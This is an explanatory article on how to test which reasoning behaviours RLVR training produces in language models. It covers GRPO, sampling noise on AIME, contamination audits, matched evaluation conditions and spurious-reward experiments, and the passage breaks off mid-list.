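# How to test which reasoning behaviours reinforcement learning produces in language models

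## What reinforcement learning does to a language model, and what a test has to establish

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training makes the right ones more likely. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and code. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts OpenAI's o1 and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 as the first models to use it successfully. The gains in score can be large. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 40,000 mathematics problems, and its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 16.67% to 46.67%.

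What a model learns to do during such training is a separate and harder question. It might plan better, make fewer arithmetic errors or check its results. It might also just become more consistent at producing solutions that it already produced some of the time.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the question and everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Because each token is drawn at random, the same question can get a different answer on each run, and an early draw can change all the later ones. Researchers call each complete run a sample.

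Models trained for reasoning write out their working before they answer. This working is called the trace, or chain of thought, and can run to thousands of tokens on a hard problem. The final answer is set apart from it, usually in a typeset box, so that a program can find it. In Lambert's example, a model has to add up the prime numbers below 20. It lists the eight primes, adds them one by one and ends with a boxed 77. A program extracts the 77 with a simple text search and compares it with the stored answer, which works, in Lambert's words, "regardless of how the model arrived at it".

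The usual measure of success is pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, averaged over problems. If a tester draws $n$ samples for each of $N$ problems, and $c_i$ of the samples for problem $i$ are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{n}.$$

A problem that the model gets right in 3 samples out of 8 therefore contributes 0.375.

### One round of training

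The most common RLVR algorithm in studies of reasoning is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In that work a second, learned model scored the answers; in RLVR the checking program takes its place. Suppose that a model answers the question about primes eight times and that three of the samples end in 77. The program gives those three a reward of 1 and the other five a reward of 0. GRPO then computes for each sample an advantage, which expresses how much better or worse it did than its group:

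$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Here the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so each correct sample has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. Every token in a sample receives that sample's advantage. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the three correct samples more probable in their contexts and the tokens in the five wrong ones less probable. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change any token's probability, and the original version of the algorithm also penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. The updated model then produces new samples, and the cycle repeats.

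The formula gives a correct sample a larger advantage when fewer samples in its group are correct. If only one of the eight samples had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65. If all eight samples are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Lambert reports that many developers therefore restrict the training set to problems that the starting model (the model just before reinforcement learning) solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

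Of the eight samples, the three correct ones might reach 77 in different ways. The first lists the primes and adds them properly. The second wrongly counts 1 as a prime, gets 78, writes "let me check", removes the 1 and gets 77. The third also counts 1 as a prime, but then makes an addition error that lowers the total by 1, so it gets 77 by luck. All three receive +1.29 on every token, including the tokens where the third sample makes its two mistakes. One of the wrong samples might also write "let me check", but add the same faulty list again and confirm 78. It receives −0.77 on every token, including those in the check.

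The reward does not depend on how the model reaches its answer. Some training recipes also reward the format of the response, but that changes little. Wang and colleagues, for example, gave 2 points for a correct answer in the required format, 1 point for a correct answer in the wrong format and −1 for anything else.

As Lambert puts it, the algorithm raises the likelihood of behaviours that correlate with correct answers. In the invented group, the phrase "let me check" occurs once in a correct sample and once in a wrong one, so it makes a net gain of 1.29 − 0.77 = 0.52, leaving aside sample lengths and clipping. A phrase that occurred at the same rate in correct and wrong samples would gain nothing, because the pushes up and down would cancel. The update is the same whether a behaviour produces the correct answer or only accompanies it, as when a model tends to add a confirming check to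 sums it has already worked out without difficulty.

### Four claims that one finding can support

A reasoning behaviour is something recognisable that a model does while solving a problem, such as planning, checking a result or abandoning an approach that has failed. An observer can find it in a single trace, even one that ends in a wrong answer. Accuracy is the share of final answers that are correct over many samples. Ability is the range of problems the model can solve when given many attempts. If a model solves a problem once in 200 samples, its accuracy on that problem is very low, but the problem is within its ability. Training could raise that rate to 150 in 200 without adding any problems to those the model can solve.

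A phrase that describes a behaviour is also weaker evidence than the behaviour itself. Lambert prints a DeepSeek-R1 trace for a request to write a short poem about a goldfish. The trace contains the words "Let me check the rhythm and flow", but the model then moves on without examining the rhythm or correcting a line.

Suppose a researcher compares a model before and after RLVR and finds that the trained model writes "let me check" several times in each trace, while the original almost never did. Four different claims might follow.

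- **Frequency:** the model checks its work more often than it did.
- **Ability:** the model can now solve problems that it could not solve before.
- **Use:** the checking helps to produce the correct answers.
- **Origin:** the reinforcement learning caused the change, and not some other difference between the two models or between the two test conditions.

The count supports the frequency claim, provided that the phrase usually marks a real check. It supports none of the other three by itself.

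In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that making a model write "Wait" more often does not necessarily improve its accuracy. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, with GRPO. After training, the model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, up from 0.3, and its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.00% to 19.32%. When the researchers instead made the starting model write "Wait" by a fixed rule, at places where it had just finished a block of formulas and was opening a new heading, its pass@1 fell to 4.48%. The RL-trained model's own pauses may still be useful, since they come at moments that the rule did not reproduce, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the placement is what matters.

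A behaviour can help a model reach correct answers even if training does not change how often it appears. For example, a model might check its work in one trace in ten, usually catch a real error when it does, and check at the same rate after training. Its score might still rise because it multiplies more reliably. If this also let it finish long calculations that it could never finish before, it would have gained an ability, but not because of checking. Alternatively, a checking phrase might become more common because it happened to accompany correct answers early in training, even though it does not help the model. Reinforcement learning would then have caused the change in frequency without producing a useful behaviour or a new ability.

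Origin differs from the other three because there must first be a change to explain, and it is the easiest to assume without evidence. The later model may have had a different prompt or a longer output limit, or its developers may have fine-tuned it on worked solutions full of self-checks before reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek-R1-Zero avoids the fine-tuning problem because it went straight from pretraining into reinforcement learning, with rewards only for accuracy and format, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover the model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that, according to DeepSeek, the model learned its own strategies this way, including how to verify its workings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and says that such behaviours "arise spontaneously"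 from the model's interaction with the training environment.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) report evidence against the stronger wording in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They drew 2,048 samples from a starting model on the hardest problems of AIME 2024 and found correct solutions with long traces and reflective passages before any reinforcement learning. They picked the examples by hand, so the finding establishes that the behaviour existed but not how common it was. The two accounts are compatible if pretraining supplied the behaviour and reinforcement learning made it frequent. A claim about the behaviour's origin therefore has to specify whether it means when the behaviour first appeared or when it became frequent.

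### Sharpening or new skills

Researchers disagree about what RLVR mostly does. Some hold that it sharpens the model, raising the probability of solutions the starting model could already produce without adding new ones. *DeepSeekMath* contains an early statement of this view. After reinforcement learning, the most common answer among many samples was correct more often, but the share of problems with at least one correct sample did not grow. The paper concluded that training seemed to have made correct answers already among the candidates more likely, rather than improving "fundamental capabilities". It added that this might be because of its own set-up, in which all the training questions came from the data of an earlier training stage and the sampling was plain. Yue and colleagues later found broader support for this view across several model families and algorithms, and concluded that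 the abilities of current RLVR models come from the starting model and stay within its bounds.

There is also a theoretical argument for this view. GRPO learns only from samples the model produces, so if none is correct, none earns a reward and the training has nothing to reinforce.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) accepts that a model cannot learn from problems it never solves, but argues that it can improve at the simple steps those problems require by training on tasks where it does succeed, and that the improved steps then combine into long solutions that were absent before. As a hypothetical example, if a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it succeeds in about 35 attempts out of 100, even though no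 single step is new.

Part of the disagreement is about where sharpening ends and a new skill begins. A researcher who samples the earlier model several thousand times will probably find the ten-step solution and call the change sharpening, while one who stops at 100 samples will probably miss it and report a new skill. If the solution took 40 steps, the earlier model's success rate would be below one in a trillion, and saying that it "could already" solve the problem would mean very little. A claim about a model's "ability" is therefore testable only if it specifies the number of attempts.

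Taken literally, "sharpening" would mean exaggerating the starting model's own preferences, so that its most likely answers become even more likely, whether or not they are correct. Zhang and colleagues tried this by sampling whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability. On MATH-500, a set of 500 easier competition problems, pass@1 rose by 2 to 4 percentage points for the three models they tested. On AIME there was no consistent gain, though this may be partly because the method left more responses without a final answer within the 8,192-token limit. It seems that a model's most likely answer to a hard problem is often wrong, so a sharpening account of RLVR has to include the reward's role in selecting which existing solutions to strengthen.

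The answer matters for predicting where gains will carry over. If a model has learned to catch its own errors, it should also improve in other fields where it can recognise them. If its arithmetic has become more reliable, it should improve on problems that involve arithmetic, but hardly at all on proofs without numbers. If training has mostly made familiar contest solutions more consistent, the gains should fade as problems become less like contest problems. Lambert writes that improvements do extend to some domains that the models never saw in training, but we can't tell from a rise in score which domains will improve next.

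It also matters to anyone who reads traces as evidence of how a model reached its answer, whether to find mistakes or to watch for misconduct. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut traces short at successive points and measured how much the probability of the model's final answer shifted. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the answer came to depend less on the trace during RLVR on 19 of 40 puzzle tasks. On 18 of the 40, this dependence ended close to zero, so the model's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote any reasoning. Many of these puzzles probably never required written reasoning, since the model improved about as much on the low-dependence tasks when the researchers trained it to answer directly. Dependence reliably grew on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

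## Why a contest mathematics score cannot separate reasoning behaviours

A contest score combines everything a model needs to reach a correct answer into one number, so models with quite different strengths can get the same score. Take two models that solve each problem in two steps, first finding a plan and then carrying it out. One finds a correct plan 90% of the time and executes it correctly 50% of the time. The other has the figures reversed. If success at one step does not depend on success at the other, both score

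$$0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45.$$

The model with the good plans fails mostly through slips in execution, and the other fails mostly because it starts from a wrong idea. Even a million problems would not separate them, because the tester would know the 45% very precisely but still have one equation with two unknowns. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind does not help to choose between them.

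Gains in score are ambiguous in the same way. If the good planner rises from 45% to 63% after RLVR, its execution may have improved from 50% to 70%, or it may plan and execute as before but have learned to catch its mistakes. Correcting just under a third of the 55% of attempts that used to fail would add the same 18 points. Better planning alone cannot explain the gain, since perfect plans with 50% execution would score only 50%, but a tester who has only the scores cannot rule it out without knowing that execution started at 50%. To find that out, the tester has to supply or grade the parts of a solution separately.

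### Correct answers from unsound reasoning

The two-step example assumes that a correct answer requires a correct plan and correct execution. The lucky sum of primes was an exception, and contest problems allow others. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. A model can do much better than that without solving the problem. It might extend a pattern from a few small cases without proof, or assume that a figure is symmetric when the problem does not say so.

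*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, reports scores for both final answers and full proofs. On its final-answer contests, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 85.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 82.3%. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where graders mark the whole argument, Gemini scored 74.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%. The paper warns that the olympiad's six problems are too few to rank models reliably. Proof marks also depend on how fully a model writes out its argument, so a low mark can come from an omitted detail. Still, Gemini led by 3.5 points on final answers but trailed by about 21 on proofs, which is a reason not to treat a final-answer score as a measure of sound reasoning.

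### The error that comes from having thirty problems

The AIME has 15 problems a paper and two papers a year, so the usual yearly test set has 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points. A tester who wants to know how well a model does at this kind of mathematics has to treat the 30 as a sample from all the problems that the contest might have set. At 50% accuracy, with one attempt per problem, the standard error is

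$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091,$$

or about 9 points. A 95% interval around a score of 50% would run from roughly 32% to 68%.

Part of this error comes from the choice of problems and part from the random draws with which a model writes its answers. If $p_i$ is the model's true success rate on problem $i$, and the tester draws $n$ samples for each of $N$ problems, the squared standard error is approximately

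$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{N} + \frac{\text{mean}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{N\,n}.$$

More samples per problem shrink only the second term, which is the sampling noise. If the model solves every problem either always or never, the second term is already zero, so all 9 points of error come from the choice of problems and repeating the test does not reduce the error. If the success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, drawing 32 samples per problem cuts the sampling noise to about 1.3 points but leaves an error of 5.3 points from the choice of problems. Similarly, asking 30 voters the same question 32 times gives an accurate picture of those 30 people but hardly any extra information about the electorate.

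Averaging many runs is now common. For example, *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) averages 32 runs on AIME 2025 and AIME 2026. That is enough to support a claim about those 60 problems, but a claim that the model has become better at contest mathematics needs more problems. At 50% accuracy, reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 625 problems in the worst case, or about 21 years of the AIME.

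Pooling several years of problems reduces the standard error, but older problems are more likely to have been in the training data. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) combined AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 into a set of 135, then removed 53 that overlapped with the training data and two that overlapped with the validation data. Only two of the 30 problems from 2022 remained. The standard error is largest at a score of 50%, where it is 4.3 points for the full set and 5.6 for the remaining 80 problems.

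These figures understate the precision of comparing one model before and after training, because both versions face the same problems and the difficulty of the set partly cancels out. How much it cancels depends on how evenly the gain is spread across problems. If training raises the success rate by 10 points on every problem, the choice of problems hardly matters. If the model gains six problems and loses three on a 30-problem set, the average gain is also 10 points, but its standard error is about 10 points too. Publishing results for each problem therefore helps, as *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) did for changes of prompt. With a revised prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 8 to 10 correct out of 30, gaining two problems and losing none. Some of that gain may be run-to-run variation, since in the same work GPT-4o-mini solved four problems and then three with an identical prompt.

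### How published gains held up when researchers repeated the tests

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the reported progress on small models could be noise. It tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, changing one test condition at a time. Changing only the random seed, which fixes the draws of tokens, moved AIME 2024 scores by up to 15 points over 20 runs. Changing the temperature, which controls how strongly the draws favour likely tokens, also moved scores by up to 15 points across the benchmarks. One model's AIME 2024 score differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. The paper recommends using at least ten seeds for a contest of this size.

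They then tested published models under one standard set-up, with ten runs each on the AIME. Scores on AIME 2024 were often well below those in the original papers. For instance, OpenRS was originally reported to gain 10–15% over R1-Distill, a small model that DeepSeek trained on traces from a larger one. In the new tests, one version of OpenRS scored 0.2 points higher than R1-Distill on AIME 2024 and 1 point lower on AIME 2025. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, for some of the models.

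| Starting model | After reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Open-RS1 | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | STILL-3 | 28.7 → 34.7 | 22.3 → 24.0 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepScaleR | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | LIMR | 20.7 → 30.7 | 8.7 → 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Oat-Zero | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Open Reasoner Zero | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 |

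Hochlehnert and colleagues argue that the gains over R1-Distill mostly fall within the range of R1-Distill's own single runs. This test is stricter than necessary, because an average of ten runs varies much less than one run. By their figures, STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 times its standard error from sampling, yet they count it among the models with no significant improvement. Sampling noise probably does not explain that gain, but the choice of problems might, since the gain on AIME 2025 was only 1.7 points.

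The two models built on Qwen2.5-Math show the same pattern more strongly. They gained 7 to 10 points on the 2024 problems and none on the 2025 problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues read this as overfitting to the older contest. They also describe AIME 2025 as the harder contest, so weak models may have had less chance to improve on it. Contamination is another possible explanation, and *MathArena* (2025) found that it had affected earlier benchmarks.

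Larger gains are less likely to be due to chance. Open Reasoner Zero improved by about 16 points on both contests. Wang and colleagues reported a 30-point rise, or nine more problems out of 30, with a standard error of about 8 points if the model still solved every problem it had solved before. The repeat tests mainly undermine claims that one training recipe beats another by a few points.

### Training on the test questions

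Developers normally train a model on one set of problems and test it on another, so that a good score cannot come from memorised answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, broke this rule on purpose. They trained two Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in the normal way, then trained fresh copies directly on the test problems and called these copies oracles. Their Oracle Performance Gap compares the two on the test set:

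$$\text{OPG} = \frac{\text{oracle's score} - \text{normally trained model's score}}{\text{oracle's score}}.$$

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model started at 68.80%. It reached 74.04% with normal training and 74.00% when it trained on the test problems. The gap between these two kinds of training was also close to zero on school arithmetic, on a mixed collection that includes AIME problems, and on Spanish medical examinations. The gap was much larger with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given solutions. On MATH, the model scored 64.20% after fine-tuning on the test set and 42.00% after fine-tuning on worked solutions from the training set. But both scores are below the starting 68.80%, so this fine-tuning harmed the model and is a poor comparison.

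Chen and colleagues conclude that doing well on unseen problems no longer shows that an RL-trained model generalises. A less worrying explanation for the missing gap is that GRPO is a slow way to memorise a test, since it reinforces only the model's own answers. The gain may also have had little to do with particular problems. A tenth of the medical training set raised the 7B model from 52.24% to 72.94%, and the full set raised it only to 75.20%. That looks more like a quick adjustment to the task than medical knowledge learned case by case, but the scores are compatible with either.

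The researchers ran three stress tests to look for weaknesses hidden by the good averages. For the first, they sorted MATH problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate model on each level. The 7B models had nearly equal averages, from 78.6% to 80.1%, but on the hardest level the model trained on hard problems scored 64% and the one trained on easy problems scored 52%. Part of this difference arose because the test used the training problems, which the hard-trained model had already trained on. On separate test problems, the difference at the hardest level fell to 2.5 points for the 7B models but was still 15 points for the 3B models, so the 3B averages did hide a difference in performance on hard problems.

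The second test measured whether gains extend to problems less similar to the training set. The researchers trained the models on 2,000 problems with closely related content and tested them on five sets of 80 problems, each less similar in content to the training set than the last. The 7B model gained 7.25 points on the most similar set and 1.25 on the fourth, and lost 2.50 on the least similar. The smaller model showed the same steady decline. This is good evidence that gains depend on similarity to the training problems, but the loss on the last set is weaker evidence that training does harm, since 2.5 points on 80 problems is two problems.

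In the third test, each problem came with an altered rule. To count the divisors of 12, one normally adds 1 to each exponent in its prime factorisation and multiplies the results, which gives 3 × 2 = 6. In the altered problem, the rule was to add the results instead, which gives 5, but the model multiplied and answered 6. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the altered ones. Reviewers judged about 95% of a sample of the altered problems to be solvable, so faulty questions cannot explain most of the fall. But the researchers gave this test only to RL-trained models. Without the starting models' results, the test cannot show whether reinforcement learning increased, reduced or did not affect the models' tendency to apply familiar rules instead of the stated ones.

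Chen and colleagues derive three principles for benchmarks from these tests. Benchmarks should report results separately by difficulty, include problems unlike those in training, and include problems whose stated rules contradict what a model has memorised. Their abstract lists the principles slightly differently, as sufficient difficulty, balanced evaluation and distributional robustness. Each principle replaces one average with several scores for which competing explanations would predict different results, so a tester can begin to address the identification problem.

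### Scores near the ceiling

The strongest models now solve almost every AIME problem. For its *AIME* leaderboard, Vals AI ran each model eight times on the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025, but it no longer tests new models because the scores have saturated. In the April 2026 version, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 98.13%, and the top ten of 96 models were within 2.5 points of one another. By June, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 100% on AIME 2026 and GPT-5.4 had reached 99.17% (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*), a difference of one wrong answer in 120.

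Open-weight models have reached the same ceiling. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists 19 models with scores from 147.4 to 157.4 on a general capability index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. Fourteen of them solved 28 or 29 of 30 AIME problems. The model with the lowest index score solved 29, one more than the model with the highest.

In the two-step example, a score of 98% would show that planning and execution each succeed at least 98% of the time on these problems. But scores this high leave almost no room for differences between models to show. A model that checks every line and a model that never checks can both score 98%. If a starting model already scores 96%, reinforcement learning can add little more than one problem in 30, however much it changes how the model works. The score also doesn't show whether a model could solve much harder problems. In April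 2026, *Riemann-Bench* (2026) reported that frontier models from a generation that scores close to 100% on the AIME all scored below 10% on its 25 research-level problems. Newer models may well do better, and scores on harder contests are also reaching the maximum. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies announced full marks at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

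Most controlled studies of RLVR use small models, for which the AIME is still informative. *Think Twice* (2026) compares open models with up to about 4 billion active parameters, and their scores on AIME 2026 range from 0% to 73%.

### What contest scores are good for

Contest scores remain popular for good reasons. *SOD* (2026) points out that automatic marking of whole-number answers is unambiguous. Two laboratories that mark the same answers will therefore agree, and marking adds little to the cost of running the model. New problems are published every year, written by people with no stake in how any model performs. Models can also be compared with human contestants, the median of whom has historically solved 4 to 6 of the 15 problems.

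The richer alternatives have their own problems. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was one of the graders for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad and gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 66.1%, which human reviewers reduced to 47.0%. A computer can check proofs in a formal language line by line, which avoids such grading errors, but recent systems that write these proofs can cost over $50 per problem. A tester who saves thousands of checkpoints and samples from a training run cannot grade them all either way.

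The score is also the right evidence that a model's answers have improved, provided that the gain is large enough and the comparison is fair. Tests of particular behaviours depend on it too. Zhang and colleagues had to compare the starting model's pass@1 with and without their rule for inserting "Wait" to find that the rule had made the model perform worse.

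## Setting up a fair comparison between the model before and after training

In a fair comparison, reinforcement learning is the only difference between the two models, and both are tested in the same way. Published comparisons often fall short of this. In a 2025 blog post, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Most of the papers reported a much lower score for the starting model than its developers or independent testers had obtained. In quite a few cases, the RL-trained model scored below the starting model's properly measured result. Some of the starting models' higher scores came from prompts that included worked examples, which Chandak and colleagues admit makes the comparison not fully fair. But adding examples to a prompt takes almost no effort, so a training method that is supposed to improve reasoning should at least outperform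 it.

### Choosing the two models

The starting model has to be the checkpoint from immediately before the reinforcement learning. Using an earlier one can mislead testers, as it would with DeepScaleR, one of the small models in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to make R1-Distill, and DeepScaleR's developers then trained R1-Distill with reinforcement learning. Wu, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested all three models under the same conditions in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 8.33%, R1-Distill 31.15% and DeepScaleR 38.54%. Their median answers were 1,114, 16,363 and 9,780 tokens long. Reinforcement learning therefore added 7 points and made the answers 40% shorter. A tester who used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the starting model would conclude that it had added 30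 points and made the answers nine times as long.

The tester also needs to decide in advance how to choose the later checkpoint. Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints that are as good as the starting model, runs each one once on 30 AIME problems and reports the best score. If success rates across the problems are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the sampling noise in each score has a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, and the best of the ten checkpoints will on average look 11 points better than it is. With 32 samples per problem, the false gain shrinks to about 2 points. Choosing the checkpoint on separate validation problems removes the false gain.

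Comparing only two checkpoints can also miss changes between them. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) counted how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in its solutions, although it could not run the code. The share of answers containing code was 65% before training, rose to about 90% within the first 15 steps of ordinary RLVR, and fell to 47% by step 150. A tester who compared the original model with a single later checkpoint could therefore conclude that RLVR encourages code or that it discourages it, depending on the checkpoint chosen.

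A single training run cannot support a claim about the training method, because two runs of the same recipe can give different results by chance. When Shao and colleagues trained with random rewards and switched off GRPO's clipping rule, some runs improved and others got worse, depending on the random seed. A researcher who trained once could have reported either result. Only more training runs can address this problem, because repeating the test with new seeds just measures the same trained model more precisely.

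### Prompt, token limit and temperature

A chat template is fixed text that marks where the user's question ends and the model's reply begins. Raw pretrained models have had little practice with it, whereas RLVR gives a model thousands of attempts in whichever template the developers use. If the test uses the same template, the starting model does badly for reasons unrelated to mathematics. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the official template substantially lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from RLVR only brought it up to the accuracy the starting model already had without the template.

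Answer format causes a similar error. The checking program marks an answer wrong if it cannot find it, so the measured score is roughly

$$\text{score} = \text{share of answers in readable form} \times \text{accuracy of those answers}.$$

If a starting model puts 70% of its answers in the required box and gets 70% of those right, it scores 49%. If training raises the share of answers in the box to 98% and changes nothing else, the score rises to 69%, and the improved formatting can be mistaken for improved reasoning. Testers can detect this by reporting how many answers the grading program could not read and marking a sample of those answers by hand.

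The blog post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that even an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. Researchers should therefore test the starting model with the prompt that works best for it, and choose that prompt using validation problems so that the choice does not inflate the test score.

The token limit matters because a model that reaches it before finishing gives no answer. A limit of 12,000 tokens would cut off most of R1-Distill's attempts at AIME 2024 but let most of DeepScaleR's finish, so part of the measured gain would come from shorter traces. If training lengthens the traces instead, a tight limit hides a real improvement.

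Temperature can have an even larger effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% on MATH-500 with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at a low temperature, and 78.5% after GRPO. Lowering the temperature without any training therefore produced two-thirds of the apparent gain. RL-trained models probably benefit less from a low temperature, because their choices are already concentrated. Karan and Du found that the GRPO model's answers clustered among those the starting model was most likely to produce. Each model should therefore run at its own best temperature, again chosen on validation problems.

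Both models also need the same number of attempts. A model that solves a problem in 20% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in five attempts 67% of the time. If a developer counts a problem as solved when any of the RL-trained model's five answers is correct, but allows the starting model only one answer, the trained model will appear to have gained 47 points even if the two models are identical. Wu, Tu and colleagues describe this kind of mismatch as a recurring pattern in the literature.

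### Which reported results shrank under matched conditions

Wu, Tu and colleagues retested published models with the same checking program, the same family of prompts and the same sampling limits, averaging 32 attempts per problem. Open-RS3's score on AIME 2024 fell from a reported 46.70% to 30.94%. Its starting model, R1-Distill, scored 31.15%, so the gain disappeared. The original figure corresponds to 14 problems out of 30, which suggests it came from a single lucky run. STILL-3 fell from 39.33% to 31.46%, also level with R1-Distill. DeepScaleR fell from 43.10% to 38.54% but still beat R1-Distill by 7 points. Polaris-7B-Preview lost 6 points.

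Other scores held up or rose. DAPO-Qwen-32B scored 51.56% in the retest, compared with a reported 50.00%, and remained far above Qwen2.5-32B's 15.62%. One version of Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning scored 6 points higher on another contest than its developers had reported. Since the original reports used various metrics and settings, Wu, Tu and colleagues present the differences as evidence of how sensitive scores are to how models are evaluated. They attribute part of STILL-3's fall to its developers' averaging over 64 samples. That cannot be right, because an average over 64 samples estimates the same pass@1 as an average over 32. A different prompt, temperature or token limit is a more likely cause.

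Even when both models are tested under the same conditions, the measured gain can depend on what those conditions are. STILL-3's lead over R1-Distill on AIME 2024 was 6.0 points in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests and 0.3 here. DeepScaleR's gain was about 8 points in their tests and 7 in these, which is a better reason to believe it than either result alone. Testing takes little compute compared with training. Running 39 models and settings on six test sets took about 3,500 GPU-hours, or 90 each.

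### Auditing the test problems for contamination

If the test problems were in the pretraining data, a model can score well by recalling solutions, and training that makes recall more reliable will appear to improve its reasoning. Wu, Zhang and colleagues devised a way to check for this without access to the pretraining data. The tester shows the model only the first part of a problem, lets it continue with its most likely tokens and checks whether it reproduces the rest word for word. The tester also measures how often the continuation contains the correct answer to the full problem.

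The table gives the percentage of problems whose missing text the model reproduced exactly.

| Test set | Part shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 80% | 65.8 | 17.8 |
| MATH-500 | 60% | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| MATH-500 | 40% | 39.2 | 0.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 80% | 56.7 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 60% | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 80% | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 60% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

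The AIME 2025 problems are newer than both models, so the successes there show how often a model can guess the last fifth of a question. Guessing no longer works when only 60% of the problem is shown, so the shorter openings are better evidence of contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six of the 30 AIME 2024 problems from these shorter openings. This makes contamination a more plausible reason why the two models built on Qwen2.5-Math in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests improved only on the 2024 contest.

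Wu, Tu and colleagues extended the audit to newer models. Given 80% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen3-14B-Base answered 58.2% correctly, but it got none right on AIME 2025. To check whether Qwen models are good at finishing questions in general, they also tested models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced 12.5% of the endings and the Llama model 19.9%, so such an ability does not explain the mathematics results.

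Even if a model passes the contamination audit, its training data may contain a paraphrase of the problem, or the solution without the question. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) warns against relying on contamination detection in reasoning models. The safest approach is to audit the starting model and include problems published after its pretraining ended.

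### Replacing the reward

Even with clean problems and equal conditions, a rise in score does not show that the model learned from being right. Training might help for some other reason, such as extra practice with the format. To find out, a researcher can repeat the training with a reward that contains little or no information about correctness. Shao and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500. They kept the training problems and the algorithm the same and changed only which samples earned a reward of 1:

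- samples with the correct answer: a gain of 29.1 points;
- samples that matched the starting model's most common answer out of 64: 27.1 points;
- samples that matched a particular wrong answer, on problems where the most common answer was wrong: 24.1 points;
- samples chosen at random, with a probability of one half: 21.4 points;
- samples with anything at all in the answer box: 13.8 points.

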